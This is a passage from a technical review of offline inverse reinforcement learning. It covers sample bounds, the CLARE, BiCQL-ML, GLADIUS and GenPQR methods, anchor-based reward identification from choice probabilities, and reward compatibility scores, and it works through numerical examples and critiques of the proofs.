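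4γ² C_v² k² |Ω| |S_e| ln(|Ω|/δ) / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

transitions, spread evenly over Ω. Ω is the set of state-action pairs the expert visits with positive probability, S_e is the set of states among them, and k is a number between 1 and 2 in typical cases. Since C_v contains another factor of 1/(1 − γ), the count grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴.

The factor |S_e| arises for the same reason as the extra factor of S in RLP's bound: the value function isn't fixed in advance.

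With 20 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, and rewards and penalties of at most 1, reaching ε = 1 takes about 12 billion transitions. If θ\* reproduces the expert exactly, this ε corresponds to an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.1 between the expert's action probabilities and the learner's. This accuracy is modest, since a learner who predicts L with probability 64% when the expert plays it 84% of the time has a divergence of about 0.1.

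The proof is loose in at least two places. It uses the largest absolute value of V, though only differences in V between next states matter. It also uses the largest model error over Ω instead of the average, so it requires the same number of samples for every state-action pair, even those the expert almost never visits. For example, a softmax expert takes an action worth 10 less than the best one about once in 22,000 visits to a state.

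Zeng and colleagues emphasise that the data need to cover only the state-action pairs the expert visits, and they describe full coverage as redundant. For a softmax expert, the two requirements differ only in states that no policy can reach. Such an expert takes every action with positive probability, so Ω includes every pair that any policy can reach.

The bound also holds for a deterministic expert, whose Ω can be small. But the transition data may then lack the outcomes of actions the expert avoids, and the likelihood keeps rising as the rewards for those actions fall. If the expert always plays L, the learner sets c to the lowest allowed value, regardless of what the model predicts about R. RLP likewise gave untried actions a low, uninformative reward.

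### Why a good fit can come with a wrong reward

Theorem 1 bounds a gap in likelihood, and the likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy that the reward produces in the learned model. Suppose again that R leads to y with probability 0.55 in the learned model. This makes R look worse than it is, so the learner must set c to 3.47 rather than 3 to match the expert, who plays R 16% of the time. The likelihood gap is then zero, but the reward is off by 0.47.

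The learned reward offsets the penalty in the same way, because only the sum r + U affects the policy. A penalty of 2 on R at s raises the learned c from 3.47 to 5.47. A planner that used this reward in the real environment, without the penalty, would value R at 5.47 + 5 = 10.47 and prefer it to L, which is worth 10. R actually earns 8, so the planner would lose 2. RLP's penalty instead lowers the learned reward directly, which made that reward safe to plan with.

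If the reward can take any value at each pair, the penalty doesn't affect the fitted policy. It can help when the reward has fewer free parameters or when demonstrations are scarce, but Theorem 1 doesn't capture this benefit because the penalty enters only through C_u, which increases the data required. Setting the penalty to zero in the calculation above would reduce the 12 billion transitions to about 6 billion.

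The theorem also compares θ̂ with θ\*, the best reward for the learned model, which may not be the true reward. Zeng and colleagues note that the gap bounds the KL divergence from the expert's policy if θ\* yields that policy. This requires some reward in the chosen class to reproduce the expert's behaviour under the estimated transitions and the penalty. A class that gives each state-action pair its own reward, with a wide enough range, can do this. A class with only a few features often can't when the model is wrong, even if it contains the true reward.

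### Finding the best reward

Solving the planning problem from scratch for every candidate reward would be slow, so the algorithm alternates between two short steps. It improves the policy once under the current reward, and then moves θ along an estimate of the gradient of L̂, which is

E[Σ γ^t ∇r along expert trajectories] − E[Σ γ^t ∇r along the policy's trajectories in the model].

In practice, the algorithm estimates each expectation from a single trajectory. The update raises the reward of what the expert did and lowers the reward of what the current policy does in the model. If only c is unknown, the updates converge when the policy plays R as often as the expert does.

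With K rounds and a step size proportional to 1/√K, apart from a term for the error in approximating Q, the average squared gradient falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. For nonlinear rewards, such as neural networks, the only computational guarantee is that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which need not be the best reward.

For rewards that are linear in θ, Zeng and colleagues prove that every point with zero gradient is a global maximum of L̂, so Theorem 1 applies to it. The problem appears to be concave in θ, which would make this result immediate, although they state that it isn't concave and use a saddle-point argument. V(s_0) is the maximum over policies of functions that are affine in θ, so it is convex, and L̂ subtracts it from a linear function.

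*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the corresponding convexity for min-max IRL, which minimises the difference between the highest achievable return, including the entropy bonus, and the return the expert collected. This objective is the surrogate with its sign reversed, apart from the discounting, the penalty and the learned model. The paper also proves that the likelihood itself need not be concave when transitions are random.

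### How many demonstrations are enough

Both L and L̂ are expectations over all the trajectories the expert might produce. Theorem 1 treats these expectations as known, so it specifies a number of transitions but not a number of demonstrations. In the example, there is about a 17% chance that all ten demonstrations start with L. The likelihood then keeps rising as c falls, so the estimate of c is its lower limit. The estimate is 2.46 if nine of the ten start with L and 3.27 if eight do, even when the learner knows the transitions exactly.

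*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) distinguishes the likelihood of a finite set of demonstrations from its expectation, but assumes known transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the same assumption and give the sharpest rate in the number n of expert trajectories. For linear rewards, they prove that both the excess KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's and a weighted squared error in θ fall as 1/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They report that earlier bounds for IRL fell only as 1/√n. Ignoring constants, reducing the divergence to 0.01 now takes on the order of 100 trajectories instead of 10,000. They also prove that no method can improve on the rate for θ by more than logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class reproduces the expert.

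The error for θ weights each direction by how strongly it affects the likelihood near the optimum. A direction that leaves behaviour unchanged gets weight zero, so the bound doesn't limit the error in that direction. In the example, the weight on c is 0.84 · 0.16 = 0.135, and the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.27 after 100 demonstrations and 0.09 after 1,000. If the learner's model gives R a probability of 0.55 of leading to y, more demonstrations shrink only the random part of the error, and the estimate converges to 3.47.

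With finitely many demonstrations, the surrogate and the likelihood can also yield different reward estimates. If R happened to lead to x unusually often, the expert would have played L in x more often too, and this luck would raise the surrogate's estimate of the reward there. The likelihood conditions on the states that occurred, so this luck doesn't affect it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two objectives agree on finite data when transitions are deterministic.

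*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound that covers both sources of error, but for a different estimator. This estimator uses penalised maximum likelihood to estimate the expert's action probabilities from one long run of expert data, then reconstructs a reward by least squares. When the transitions are unknown, the error bound is the sum of contributions from the estimated policy, the approximation of the transitions and the iterative solver. The estimator targets one reward, chosen by convention from those that fit the expert, so a small error doesn't imply that the result is close to the expert's actual reward.

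### Results on simulated robots

Zeng and colleagues tested Offline ML-IRL on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained the model on transitions from D4RL, a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, with the rewards removed. The "medium" datasets contain a million transitions from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" contains all the transitions gathered while training a policy up to a set level, and "medium-expert" includes a million transitions from an expert-level policy. The expert data was 1, 5 or 10 trajectories of 1,000 steps each.

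The baselines were behavioural cloning; ValueDICE, which imitates the expert by matching its occupancy measure; and CLARE, an earlier offline IRL method discussed below. The table gives average returns over six random seeds with five expert trajectories.

| Robot and transition data | Offline ML-IRL | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
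| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Walker2d, medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL had the highest average in 19 of 27 comparisons across the three amounts of expert data, and all eight exceptions were on Hopper. Zeng and colleagues describe the shortfall in such cases as small, but it was 20% on Hopper with medium data and five trajectories. Behavioural cloning and ValueDICE used only the expert trajectories, so part of Offline ML-IRL's advantage elsewhere may come from its additional data.

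The results fit the emphasis on coverage. Replacing the medium data with medium-expert data raised the HalfCheetah score from 63% to 92% of the expert's. Adding demonstrations had little effect. With medium-expert data, the HalfCheetah score was 10,812 with one demonstration and 11,276 with ten. The experiments don't test the theorem's numbers, because the theorem covers finite state spaces and these robots have continuous states and actions. The penalty was also a heuristic, based on the variances predicted by an ensemble of neural networks.

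To test the reward separately, Zeng and colleagues learned it with medium-expert data, used it to label the medium-replay transitions and trained new policies on these with MOPO, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. These policies performed about as well as those trained by running Offline ML-IRL directly on the medium-replay data. This suggests that the reward is useful beyond the dataset that produced it, though only for the same robot. MOPO also applies its own uncertainty penalty, so the test doesn't show how well the reward works without one.

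### CLARE: staying where the model is accurate

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the risk that a learned reward will be too high in states the data don't cover. It also alternates between reward and policy updates in a learned model. The reward update raises rewards on expert data and lowers them on trajectories generated by the model. It also adds a weight β(s, a) for each recorded pair, which is positive where the model is accurate and negative for expert pairs where it isn't.

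The guarantee concerns the return of a policy. With rewards between −1 and 1, and returns normalised so that two policies differ by at most 2, the expert's advantage over any policy is at most

(2γ / (1 − γ)) · (average model error along the policy's path in the model) + 2 · (distance from the policy's occupancy to the demonstrations) + 2 · (distance from the demonstrations to the expert's true occupancy).

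All errors and distances are in total variation, which is half the L1 distance. Unlike Theorem 1 of Zeng and colleagues, this bound includes a term for having finitely many demonstrations, but it doesn't show how that term depends on their number. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the model error by 198, so an average error of just over 1% makes it uninformative.

Yue and colleagues derive the weights that minimise this bound. At γ = 0.99, the resulting target keeps the expert's occupancy except at state-action pairs whose model error is more than about one percentage point above the minimum, and it moves the weight of those pairs to the most accurately modelled ones. The derivation requires the true model error, which is unknown. The implementation instead uses an ensemble's predicted variance and a threshold that the user tunes, and the theorem doesn't cover this substitution.

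In the original CLARE experiments, which used 10,000 recorded steps per dataset, CLARE beat the other methods in 11 of 12 comparisons. It scored 4,889 on HalfCheetah with equal amounts of expert and medium data, far above the 841 that Zeng and colleagues reported for it. The mix of data probably explains much of the difference. CLARE spreads the reassigned weight evenly over all well-modelled data points, whether or not they came from an expert. Zeng and colleagues' medium dataset contains 5,000 expert steps and a million others, so nearly all of that weight can go to mediocre behaviour. Zeng and colleagues give essentially the same explanation.

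### BiCQL-ML: replacing the model with cautious values

*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) uses neither a learned model nor a separate policy. It estimates Q directly from recorded transitions with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data, and then adjusts the reward. Park points out that with Q held fixed, the likelihood doesn't depend on the reward, so its gradient is zero. The method therefore fits the reward to Q(s, a) − γV(s′) instead.

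With this substitute, the update would leave the reward unchanged if Q were the exact soft value function for the current reward, because Q(s, a) − γV(s′) would then equal that reward on average. The reward changes only because of the conservative term in the Q-learning step and any approximation error. The conservative term is the negative log-likelihood of the actions in the whole dataset, so when the dataset includes non-expert data, the method partly fits the behaviour of whoever collected them.

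Park proves convergence to a unique solution by assuming that one full round of updates brings any two rewards closer together. The proof defines the reward update as maximising the likelihood with Q fixed, but the likelihood doesn't depend on the reward when Q is fixed, so the result doesn't cover the algorithm as implemented. Park's second theorem states that the expert earns the highest possible return under the learned reward. This conflicts with the assumption that the expert follows a softmax policy, unless the expert chooses actions uniformly. For example, an expert who chooses action L 84% of the time and action R 16% of the time must value L more, and would earn more by always choosing L.

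The case for BiCQL-ML is therefore empirical. With a single expert trajectory, it outperformed behavioural cloning, ValueDICE and an adversarial imitation method on three of four MuJoCo robots. ValueDICE was slightly ahead on the fourth, HalfCheetah. Park didn't compare it with Offline ML-IRL or CLARE. To score the learned reward, Park trained a policy on it in the simulator, so the reported returns depend on online training that behavioural cloning doesn't get.

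## Recovering one reward from the probabilities of an expert's choices

Maximum likelihood can't distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy. For a softmax expert, the choice probabilities determine everything about the reward except one number per state. Economists determine that number by fixing the reward of a single action in each state, and several recent methods for offline IRL build on the same idea.

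### One model with two explanations

In the economists' version, the dynamic discrete choice model, the agent always takes the best action. Its payoff for action a in state s is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random shock that the agent observes and the analyst doesn't. The manager of a bus company, for example, may keep a worn engine for another month because no mechanic is free. The standard model assumes that the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean 0:

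P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x + 0.577))).

The largest of several Gumbel variables, each shifted by its own Q(s, a), also has a Gumbel distribution, so the best action has expected value V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), and action a is best with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The same formulas hold for a softmax expert with an entropy bonus. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the same reward leads to the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories in both models. An offline dataset therefore can't show whether an expert randomises on purpose or responds to something the analyst can't see.

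In the economic version, −ln π(a|s) is the average shock to action a when the agent picks it. If the agent picks one action 80% of the time and another 20%, these averages are 0.22 and 1.61. The second is larger because the agent picks the less attractive action only when its shock is unusually favourable.

### From choice probabilities to rewards

Since ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], every reward that fits a softmax expert has the form

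r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where the expectation is over the next state after a. This is the recipe for feasible rewards from the first section with −ln π(a|s) as the margin G. Only V is still free, and changing it amounts to potential shaping. Setting V = 0 gives the simplest reward that fits, which is ln π itself.

Now suppose that one action a₀ in each state, called the anchor, has reward 0. For this action the formula becomes

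V(s) = −ln π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀].

This is the equation for the value of a policy that always plays the anchor and collects a running reward of −ln π(a₀|s). With a discount factor below 1, it has exactly one bounded solution, and putting that solution into the formula gives the reward of every other action. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If the anchor has a known nonzero reward, one adds it to the running reward.

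In an example with a single state and γ = 0.9, the expert plays a with probability 0.8 and the anchor with probability 0.2. The running reward is −ln 0.2 = 1.609, so V = 1.609/(1 − 0.9) = 16.09. The reward of a is then ln 0.8 + 16.09 − 0.9 · 16.09 = 1.386. In the economic version, the agent's payoff averages 1.609 per period whichever action it picks. When it picks the anchor, the reward is 0 and the shock averages 1.609. When it picks a, the reward is 1.386 and the shock averages 0.223.

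### What the data must contain

The equation for V involves the states reached by always playing the anchor, so the data must show how often the expert picks the anchor in those states. This can be easy or impossible, depending on the choice of anchor.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) illustrates the difference with a simulated version of the bus engine replacement problem that Rust studied in 1987. Mileage runs from 1 to 20, and the discount factor is 0.95. Keeping the engine costs as much as the current mileage and adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 to it with equal probability. Replacing the engine costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. A manager who always replaces the engine never leaves mileage 1, where the data are plentiful. A manager who always keeps it soon reaches mileage 20, but a tally of about 11,000 decisions to keep the engine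 includes only one at mileage 8 and none at 9 or 10. "Keep" would therefore be a poor anchor even for an analyst who knew its cost.

Rare actions cause a second problem, because logarithms magnify errors in small probabilities. After n visits to a state, the standard error of ln π is about √((1 − π)/(nπ)). With 100 visits, it is 0.2 for an action with probability 0.2 and about 1 for an action with probability 0.01. The rarer action also has a 37% chance of never occurring in those visits, in which case the estimate of ln π is minus infinity.

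In the single-state problem, estimating V from 100 observations gives a standard error of about 2, because dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error in the running reward by ten. The estimated reward of a has a standard error of only 0.25, because the current and next states have the same V and its error mostly cancels. When the next state differs from the current one, the errors in V may not cancel.

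In the running example with tenfold rewards, R is the natural anchor in x because its reward there is 0, but the expert plays it only about once in 22,000 visits. A dataset with a few thousand visits to x will probably contain no such choice, and V(x) would then have no finite estimate without smoothing.

### Rust's estimator and Hotz and Miller's shortcut

Rust's nested fixed point method describes the reward with a few parameters, such as a cost per mile and a replacement cost. An inner loop solves the equations for Q and V for each candidate set of parameters, and an outer loop adjusts the parameters to maximise the likelihood. The inner loop has to cover the whole state space, which has about 10¹³ states if there are ten variables with 20 values each.

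Hotz and Miller pointed out in 1993 that the choice probabilities contain the differences between Q-values, so the inner loop is unnecessary. One can estimate the probabilities, compute V by simulating the policy that always takes the anchor action, and calculate the rewards from V and the probabilities. The bus problem doesn't require simulation, because replacement always leads back to mileage 1. A softmax manager replaces an engine at mileage 1 about 9.3% of the time, so V(1) = (−5 − ln 0.093)/0.05, or about −52.4. The same calculation for mileages 2 to 5 gives an average V of −54.25. The reward for keeping the engine at mileage 1 is then ln 0.907 − 52.44 + 0.95 · 54.25 = −1.00, which is the true value.

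Most problems have no action that resets the state, so the simulation requires an estimate of the transition probabilities. Adusumilli and Eckardt avoided estimating them in 2019 by learning V directly from recorded transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. Kang shows that the updates in one version of their method can diverge because the recorded states follow the expert's policy, while the equation follows the always-anchor policy.

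His example has two states and no rewards, so the true value is 0 in both. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and γ = 0.99. The learner describes both values with one parameter, θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2. In state 1, it moves its estimate θ toward the discounted estimate for state 2, 1.98θ, which pushes θ away from 0. If 99% of the data come from state 1, this effect dominates and θ grows without limit.

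### Fitting the choices and one Bellman equation together

Kang and colleagues avoid both the transition model and these unstable updates by minimising a single loss over Q. The first part is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's choices, which determines the differences between Q-values within each state. The second part applies only when the expert took the anchor, and it determines their level. It is the squared Bellman error,

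(r(s, a₀) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s, a₀))²,

where V(s′) is the log-sum-exp of the candidate's Q-values at s′. The true Q-function minimises both parts, and it is the only function that does so in the states the expert reaches.

The expectation is hard to estimate because the data usually contain only one next state for each visit. Replacing the expectation with the observed V(s′) adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the loss. In the example with tenfold rewards, R leads with equal probability to x, worth 10, or y, worth 0.69. If R were the anchor at s, even the correct Q would have an average squared error of 21.7. Minimising that loss would favour a Q that puts the values of x and y too close together.

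Kang and colleagues correct for this with a second function, ζ(s, a), which predicts V(s′) from the current state and action. They subtract γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))², which equals the unwanted variance on average when ζ is accurate. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between a gradient step that improves ζ's predictions and one that changes Q to lower the corrected loss. At the end, it returns r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a). If transitions are deterministic, there is no variance, so ζ is unnecessary.

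The loss isn't convex in Q, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a poor solution. The proof that it doesn't uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a constant c > 0 such that

½‖∇g(θ)‖² ≥ c · (g(θ) − min g).

Under this condition, the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum. Kang and colleagues prove that the likelihood and the Bellman error each satisfy the condition. A sum of two such functions need not satisfy it, so they also prove it for the sum. The regression for ζ satisfies it too, and an existing theorem on alternating gradient steps then gives convergence. With N transitions, T steps and suitable step sizes, the root-mean-square error of Q, weighted by how often the expert visits each state-action pair, falls as N^(−1/2) + T^(−1/4). This result assumes that the chosen class of functions contains the true Q and that a small excess loss implies a small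 error in Q.

The theorem also assumes that small changes to the parameters can move the values of Q for every action at every sampled state, in any combination of directions. This requires at least as many parameters as values. Sufficiently wide neural networks meet the condition, but the networks in the experiments have only two hidden layers of ten units each. With 101 inputs, such a network has about 1,150 parameters, while 80,000 training states with two actions each give about 160,000 values, so the theorem doesn't cover the paper's largest experiments.

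Making the networks wide enough can bring the bias back, a problem Kang and colleagues don't discuss. The condition applies to ζ as well. In a continuous state space, each state-action pair typically appears once, so a ζ that satisfies the condition can match every observed V(s′) exactly, which makes the correction zero. The N^(−1/2) rate is easier to trust when pairs recur often in the data or transitions are deterministic.

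The experiments are nevertheless encouraging. The table gives the average percentage error of the recovered rewards in the bus problem. Rust's method used the exact transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the costs. SAmQ is an earlier method that merges similar states.

| Trajectories of 100 periods | GLADIUS | Rust's method | SAmQ | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44 | 3.62 | 4.92 | 80.55 |
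| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 1.55 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.40 | did not run | 46.45 |

Behavioural cloning fits the choices but leaves the level of Q undetermined, and its large errors show how much the recovered reward depends on that level. GLADIUS's advantage over Rust's method is more surprising, because Rust's method has more information. Kang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the data being concentrated at low mileages. In their breakdown of one experiment, GLADIUS is exact to three decimals at mileage 1, where 71% of the tallied decisions fall, but it is off by 3.2% at mileage 2, against 1.2% for Rust's method. The anchor may also contribute, since GLADIUS takes one action's reward as given, while Rust's method has to estimate both costs.

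With 1,000 trajectories, increasing the number of irrelevant variables in the state from two to 100 raised the error of GLADIUS from 1.24% to 11.35%.

### Classification followed by regression

Joint training isn't necessary, because the formula for the reward already separates into two standard problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* solves them one after the other with a method called GenPQR:

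1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, which gives an estimate of ln π(a|s).
2. Treat ln π as a reward and estimate the Q-function of the always-anchor policy, by repeatedly regressing ln π(a|s) + γQ(s′, a₀) on the state and action.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀).

In the single-state problem, the second step gives Q(a₀) = −16.09 and Q(a) = ln 0.8 − 0.9 · 16.09 = −14.71. Their difference is 1.386, as before.

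The user can also anchor the reward by choosing a reference policy μ and specifying the average reward g(s) it earns in each state, instead of fixing one action's reward. Step 2 then evaluates μ with reward ln π − g, and step 3 subtracts the average of Q under μ and adds g back. A uniform μ with g = 0 makes the rewards in each state sum to zero, which gives 0.693 and −0.693 in the single-state problem.

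Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error of the recovered reward is at most

(√(C_μ C_cov) / (1 − γ)) · (ε_F + √(d_F / n) + √(d_U / (p n))).

Here n is the number of transitions, d_U and d_F measure the complexity of the classifier and of the regression class, and p is the smallest probability of any action. ε_F measures how far a regression target can lie outside the regression class. It is large in Kang's two-state example, so the bound doesn't guarantee convergence there. C_μ is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s). For an anchor, this is 1 divided by the anchor's smallest probability. C_cov is the product of C_μ and two ratios that compare the states in the data and the states that follow them with the states that μ visits in the long run.

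The anchor's probability therefore enters the bound three times. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.01 in the single-state problem makes the last term about 89 (20^1.5) times larger, but the actual standard error of the reward after 100 observations rises only from 0.25 to about 1. In the bus problem, a manager who always replaces ends up permanently at mileage 1, while the data contain other mileages, so one of the ratios in C_cov is infinite. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, even though Hotz and Miller's calculation solves the problem easily. A related coefficient in the same analysis, which compares the always-anchor policy directly with the data, is only about 25 in the bus problem, so a sharper proof could probably remove this weakness.

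The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns the anchor's value only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor. With 200 trajectories and 311 such transitions, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and 6,280 such transitions, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. When the number of actions grew to 40 and the anchor became rarer, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR's regression uses transitions from all actions, which helps if the regression class can generalize across actions.

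### Confidence intervals

An error bound with unknown constants doesn't give a usable margin of error for a particular dataset. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus construct confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as how much better one policy is than another.

Two policies can be compared using ln π as the reward, because it differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. The difference between the policies' values is therefore the same under both rewards, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, and no anchor is needed. In the single-state problem, always playing a is worth (ln 0.8 − ln 0.2)/0.1 = 13.9 more than always playing the anchor. With 100 observations the standard error is 2.5, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about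 9 to 19. The same approach can estimate how an agent would fare after losing one of its options, because the agent's new softmax policy is also the same under both rewards.

When there are many states, the obvious way to estimate the value is to plug a fitted classifier and a fitted transition model into its formula. Flexible models smooth the data, which usually makes them biased, and the bias can be larger than the margin of error. Van der Laan and colleagues add a correction, averaged over the data, that cancels the leading part of this bias. The remaining error consists of squares and products of the errors in the fitted models. If each of those errors falls faster than n^(−1/4), the remainder is negligible and the estimate behaves like an average of n independent observations. For a broad class of such quantities, they prove that no regular estimator has a smaller large-sample variance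 than theirs.

The guarantee requires every action to have at least some minimum probability in every state. It also assumes lower bounds on the state and transition densities, which exclude deterministic transitions and, taken literally, the bus problem. Intervals for the rewards themselves and comparisons under changed transitions or a different discount factor need a normalisation such as an anchor. Van der Laan and colleagues derive a separate correction for those cases.

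### When the anchor is wrong

Suppose that the analyst sets the anchor's reward to 0 when it is really something else. The estimated V is then too low by W(s), the true return from always playing the anchor, and the recovered reward is

r(s, a) − W(s) + γE[W(s′)].

If the anchor really earns the same amount g in every state, this lowers every reward by g and does little harm. An error that varies between states is more serious. In the example with tenfold rewards, suppose the analyst uses L as the anchor everywhere. This is correct at s and in y but not in x, where L earns 10. W is then 10 at s and in x and 0 in y, so the recovered reward of R at s is 3 − 10 + 5 = −2, although its true immediate reward is 3.

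Kang and colleagues respond that the choice of anchor doesn't affect the optimal policy, so any anchor is acceptable if the goal is just to find a reward that fits. For example, playing L twice beats playing R and then L by 2 under both rewards. Adding a bonus of 3 for choosing R would make R better by 1 under both rewards too, because the bonus doesn't alter the shaping.

This defence fails when a recovered reward is used under changed transitions, which is one of the uses Kang and colleagues give for it. If R always led to x, R would be worth 13 and L would be worth 10. The wrongly anchored reward would still favour L, giving it a value of 0 and R a value of −2.

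One remedy is to measure the normalisation instead of assuming it. In a simulation with 20 actions, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* combines the expert's choices with a second dataset that records states and noisy rewards but not actions. The second dataset gives the average reward of the expert's policy in each state, which serves as the normalisation g. With 5,000 additional trajectories, the mean squared error was 0.21. GenPQR, given a correct anchor but no additional data, had an error of 0.44.

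Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's, can then recover the reward up to a constant without an anchor. Kang shows that this also requires deterministic transitions, enough overlap between the states that different actions lead to, and a perfectly trained classifier.

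### When the expert doesn't follow the softmax rule

Any policy π that gives every action a positive probability is the softmax policy of some reward, for example ln π. A good fit to the choices therefore provides no evidence for the softmax assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* states that if the assumption is false, the recovered reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

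An expert may try to take the best action but slip 20% of the time, however much is at stake. In the single-state problem, the recovered reward is then 1.386 whether the better action is really worth 0.1 or 100 more than the anchor. With several states, even the sign can be wrong. If this expert acts in the example with rewards multiplied by ten and chooses at random in y, the formula gives L in x a reward of 1.39 instead of 10, and R at s a reward of −0.93 instead of 3, even with the correct anchors (L at s, R in x and either action in y). Because of the slips, the formula assigns x only a slightly higher value than y, so R at s must have a low immediate reward to fit the expert's avoidance of it.

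An unknown noise level in a softmax expert is a less serious problem. If the shocks are τ times as large as the model assumes, choices identify only r/τ. With τ = 2, the recovered reward of 1.386 in the single-state problem corresponds to a true reward of 2.77. Rescaling does not change the ranking of policies, but the size of a reward can be interpreted only if outside information fixes the scale. This argument applies only when τ is the same in every state.

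These methods also take the discount factor as given, and a wrong value can change the recovered reward. Suppose the expert in the example with tenfold rewards doesn't discount, but the analyst assumes γ = 0.5. With the correct anchors, the recovered reward of R at s is 0.67 instead of 3. The assumed discounting gives the future reward in x less weight, so a smaller immediate reward is enough to explain why the expert sometimes chooses R.

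## Grading rewards by how nearly optimal they make the demonstrator

Mistakes by the expert can also exclude the true reward from the feasible set. Suppose the expert in the running example, with rewards at their original size, plays R at s by mistake once in a hundred episodes. A reward is then feasible only if L and R are equally good at s, so c must be exactly 0.5, and the true reward, with c = 0.3, is excluded. Yet under the true reward each mistake lowers the return by only 0.2, so the expert loses an average of 0.002 per episode.

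In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli replaced the yes-or-no test with a score. The score of a reward r is the gap

J\*(r) − J(π_E; r)

between the highest return possible under r and the expert's return under r. They call it "(non)compatibility", because a larger gap means a worse fit. The feasible set contains exactly the rewards with a gap of 0.

If the expert in the example never slips and all other rewards have their true values, the expert earns 1 and R followed by L earns c + 1 − q. The gap is therefore max(0, c − q). At q = 0.5, a reward with c = 0.52 has a gap of 0.02, and one with c = 1 has a gap of 0.5. The feasible set excludes both without distinguishing between them.

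The learner's task is then to classify rewards. The user supplies a reward and a threshold Δ, and the algorithm reports whether the reward's gap is at most Δ. If every estimated gap is within ε of the true one, accepting rewards with estimates up to Δ − ε admits only rewards whose true gap is at most Δ, while raising the cutoff to Δ + ε admits all of them.

Like the feasible set, the score doesn't show how much a planner would lose by using a candidate reward. In one of the paper's examples, an expert values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a soup at −1, and eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1. Another gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1. Both have a gap of 0.01, but by the expert's values, a planner who uses the first loses 0.01 by choosing the cake, and a planner who uses the second loses 2 by choosing the soup.

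The gap also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing every reward by ten divides the gap by ten, so any reward passes any positive threshold if it is scaled down enough. The 2025 paper *Reward Compatibility* discusses using the ratio of the two returns instead. For c = 0.6, the ratio is 1/1.1, or 0.91, at any scale. But adding 1 to every reward raises the ratio to 3/3.1, or 0.97, without changing how the policies rank. Lazzati and colleagues kept the gap, partly because most reinforcement learning theory uses it.

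### Why large state spaces call for a score

A helicopter or a car has too many possible states to list, so theorists often assume a linear MDP, in which d known features describe each state-action pair and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the amount of data needed can then depend on d instead of the number of states S.

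This assumption does not make the feasible set easier to learn. The proof uses a problem with one step, S possible starting states and two actions, a and b. The only feature is 1 for a and 0 for b, so a earns the same reward θ in every state and b earns 0. If the expert always plays a, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert plays b in one state and a in the rest, only θ = 0 is feasible, because the two actions must be equally good. To tell these cases apart, a learner has to check nearly every state, even if it can choose which states to query, so the number of queries grows in proportion to S.

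IRLO's bound contains a similar term. It requires the learner to see every state on the expert's path, and each of S equally likely starting states has probability 1/S.

Grading rewards by the gap means the learner doesn't need to find the one state where the two experts differ. If all starting states are equally likely, the expert who plays b in that state loses θ/S, which is at most a millionth when there are a million states. The two experts therefore have nearly the same scores, even though their feasible sets are completely different.

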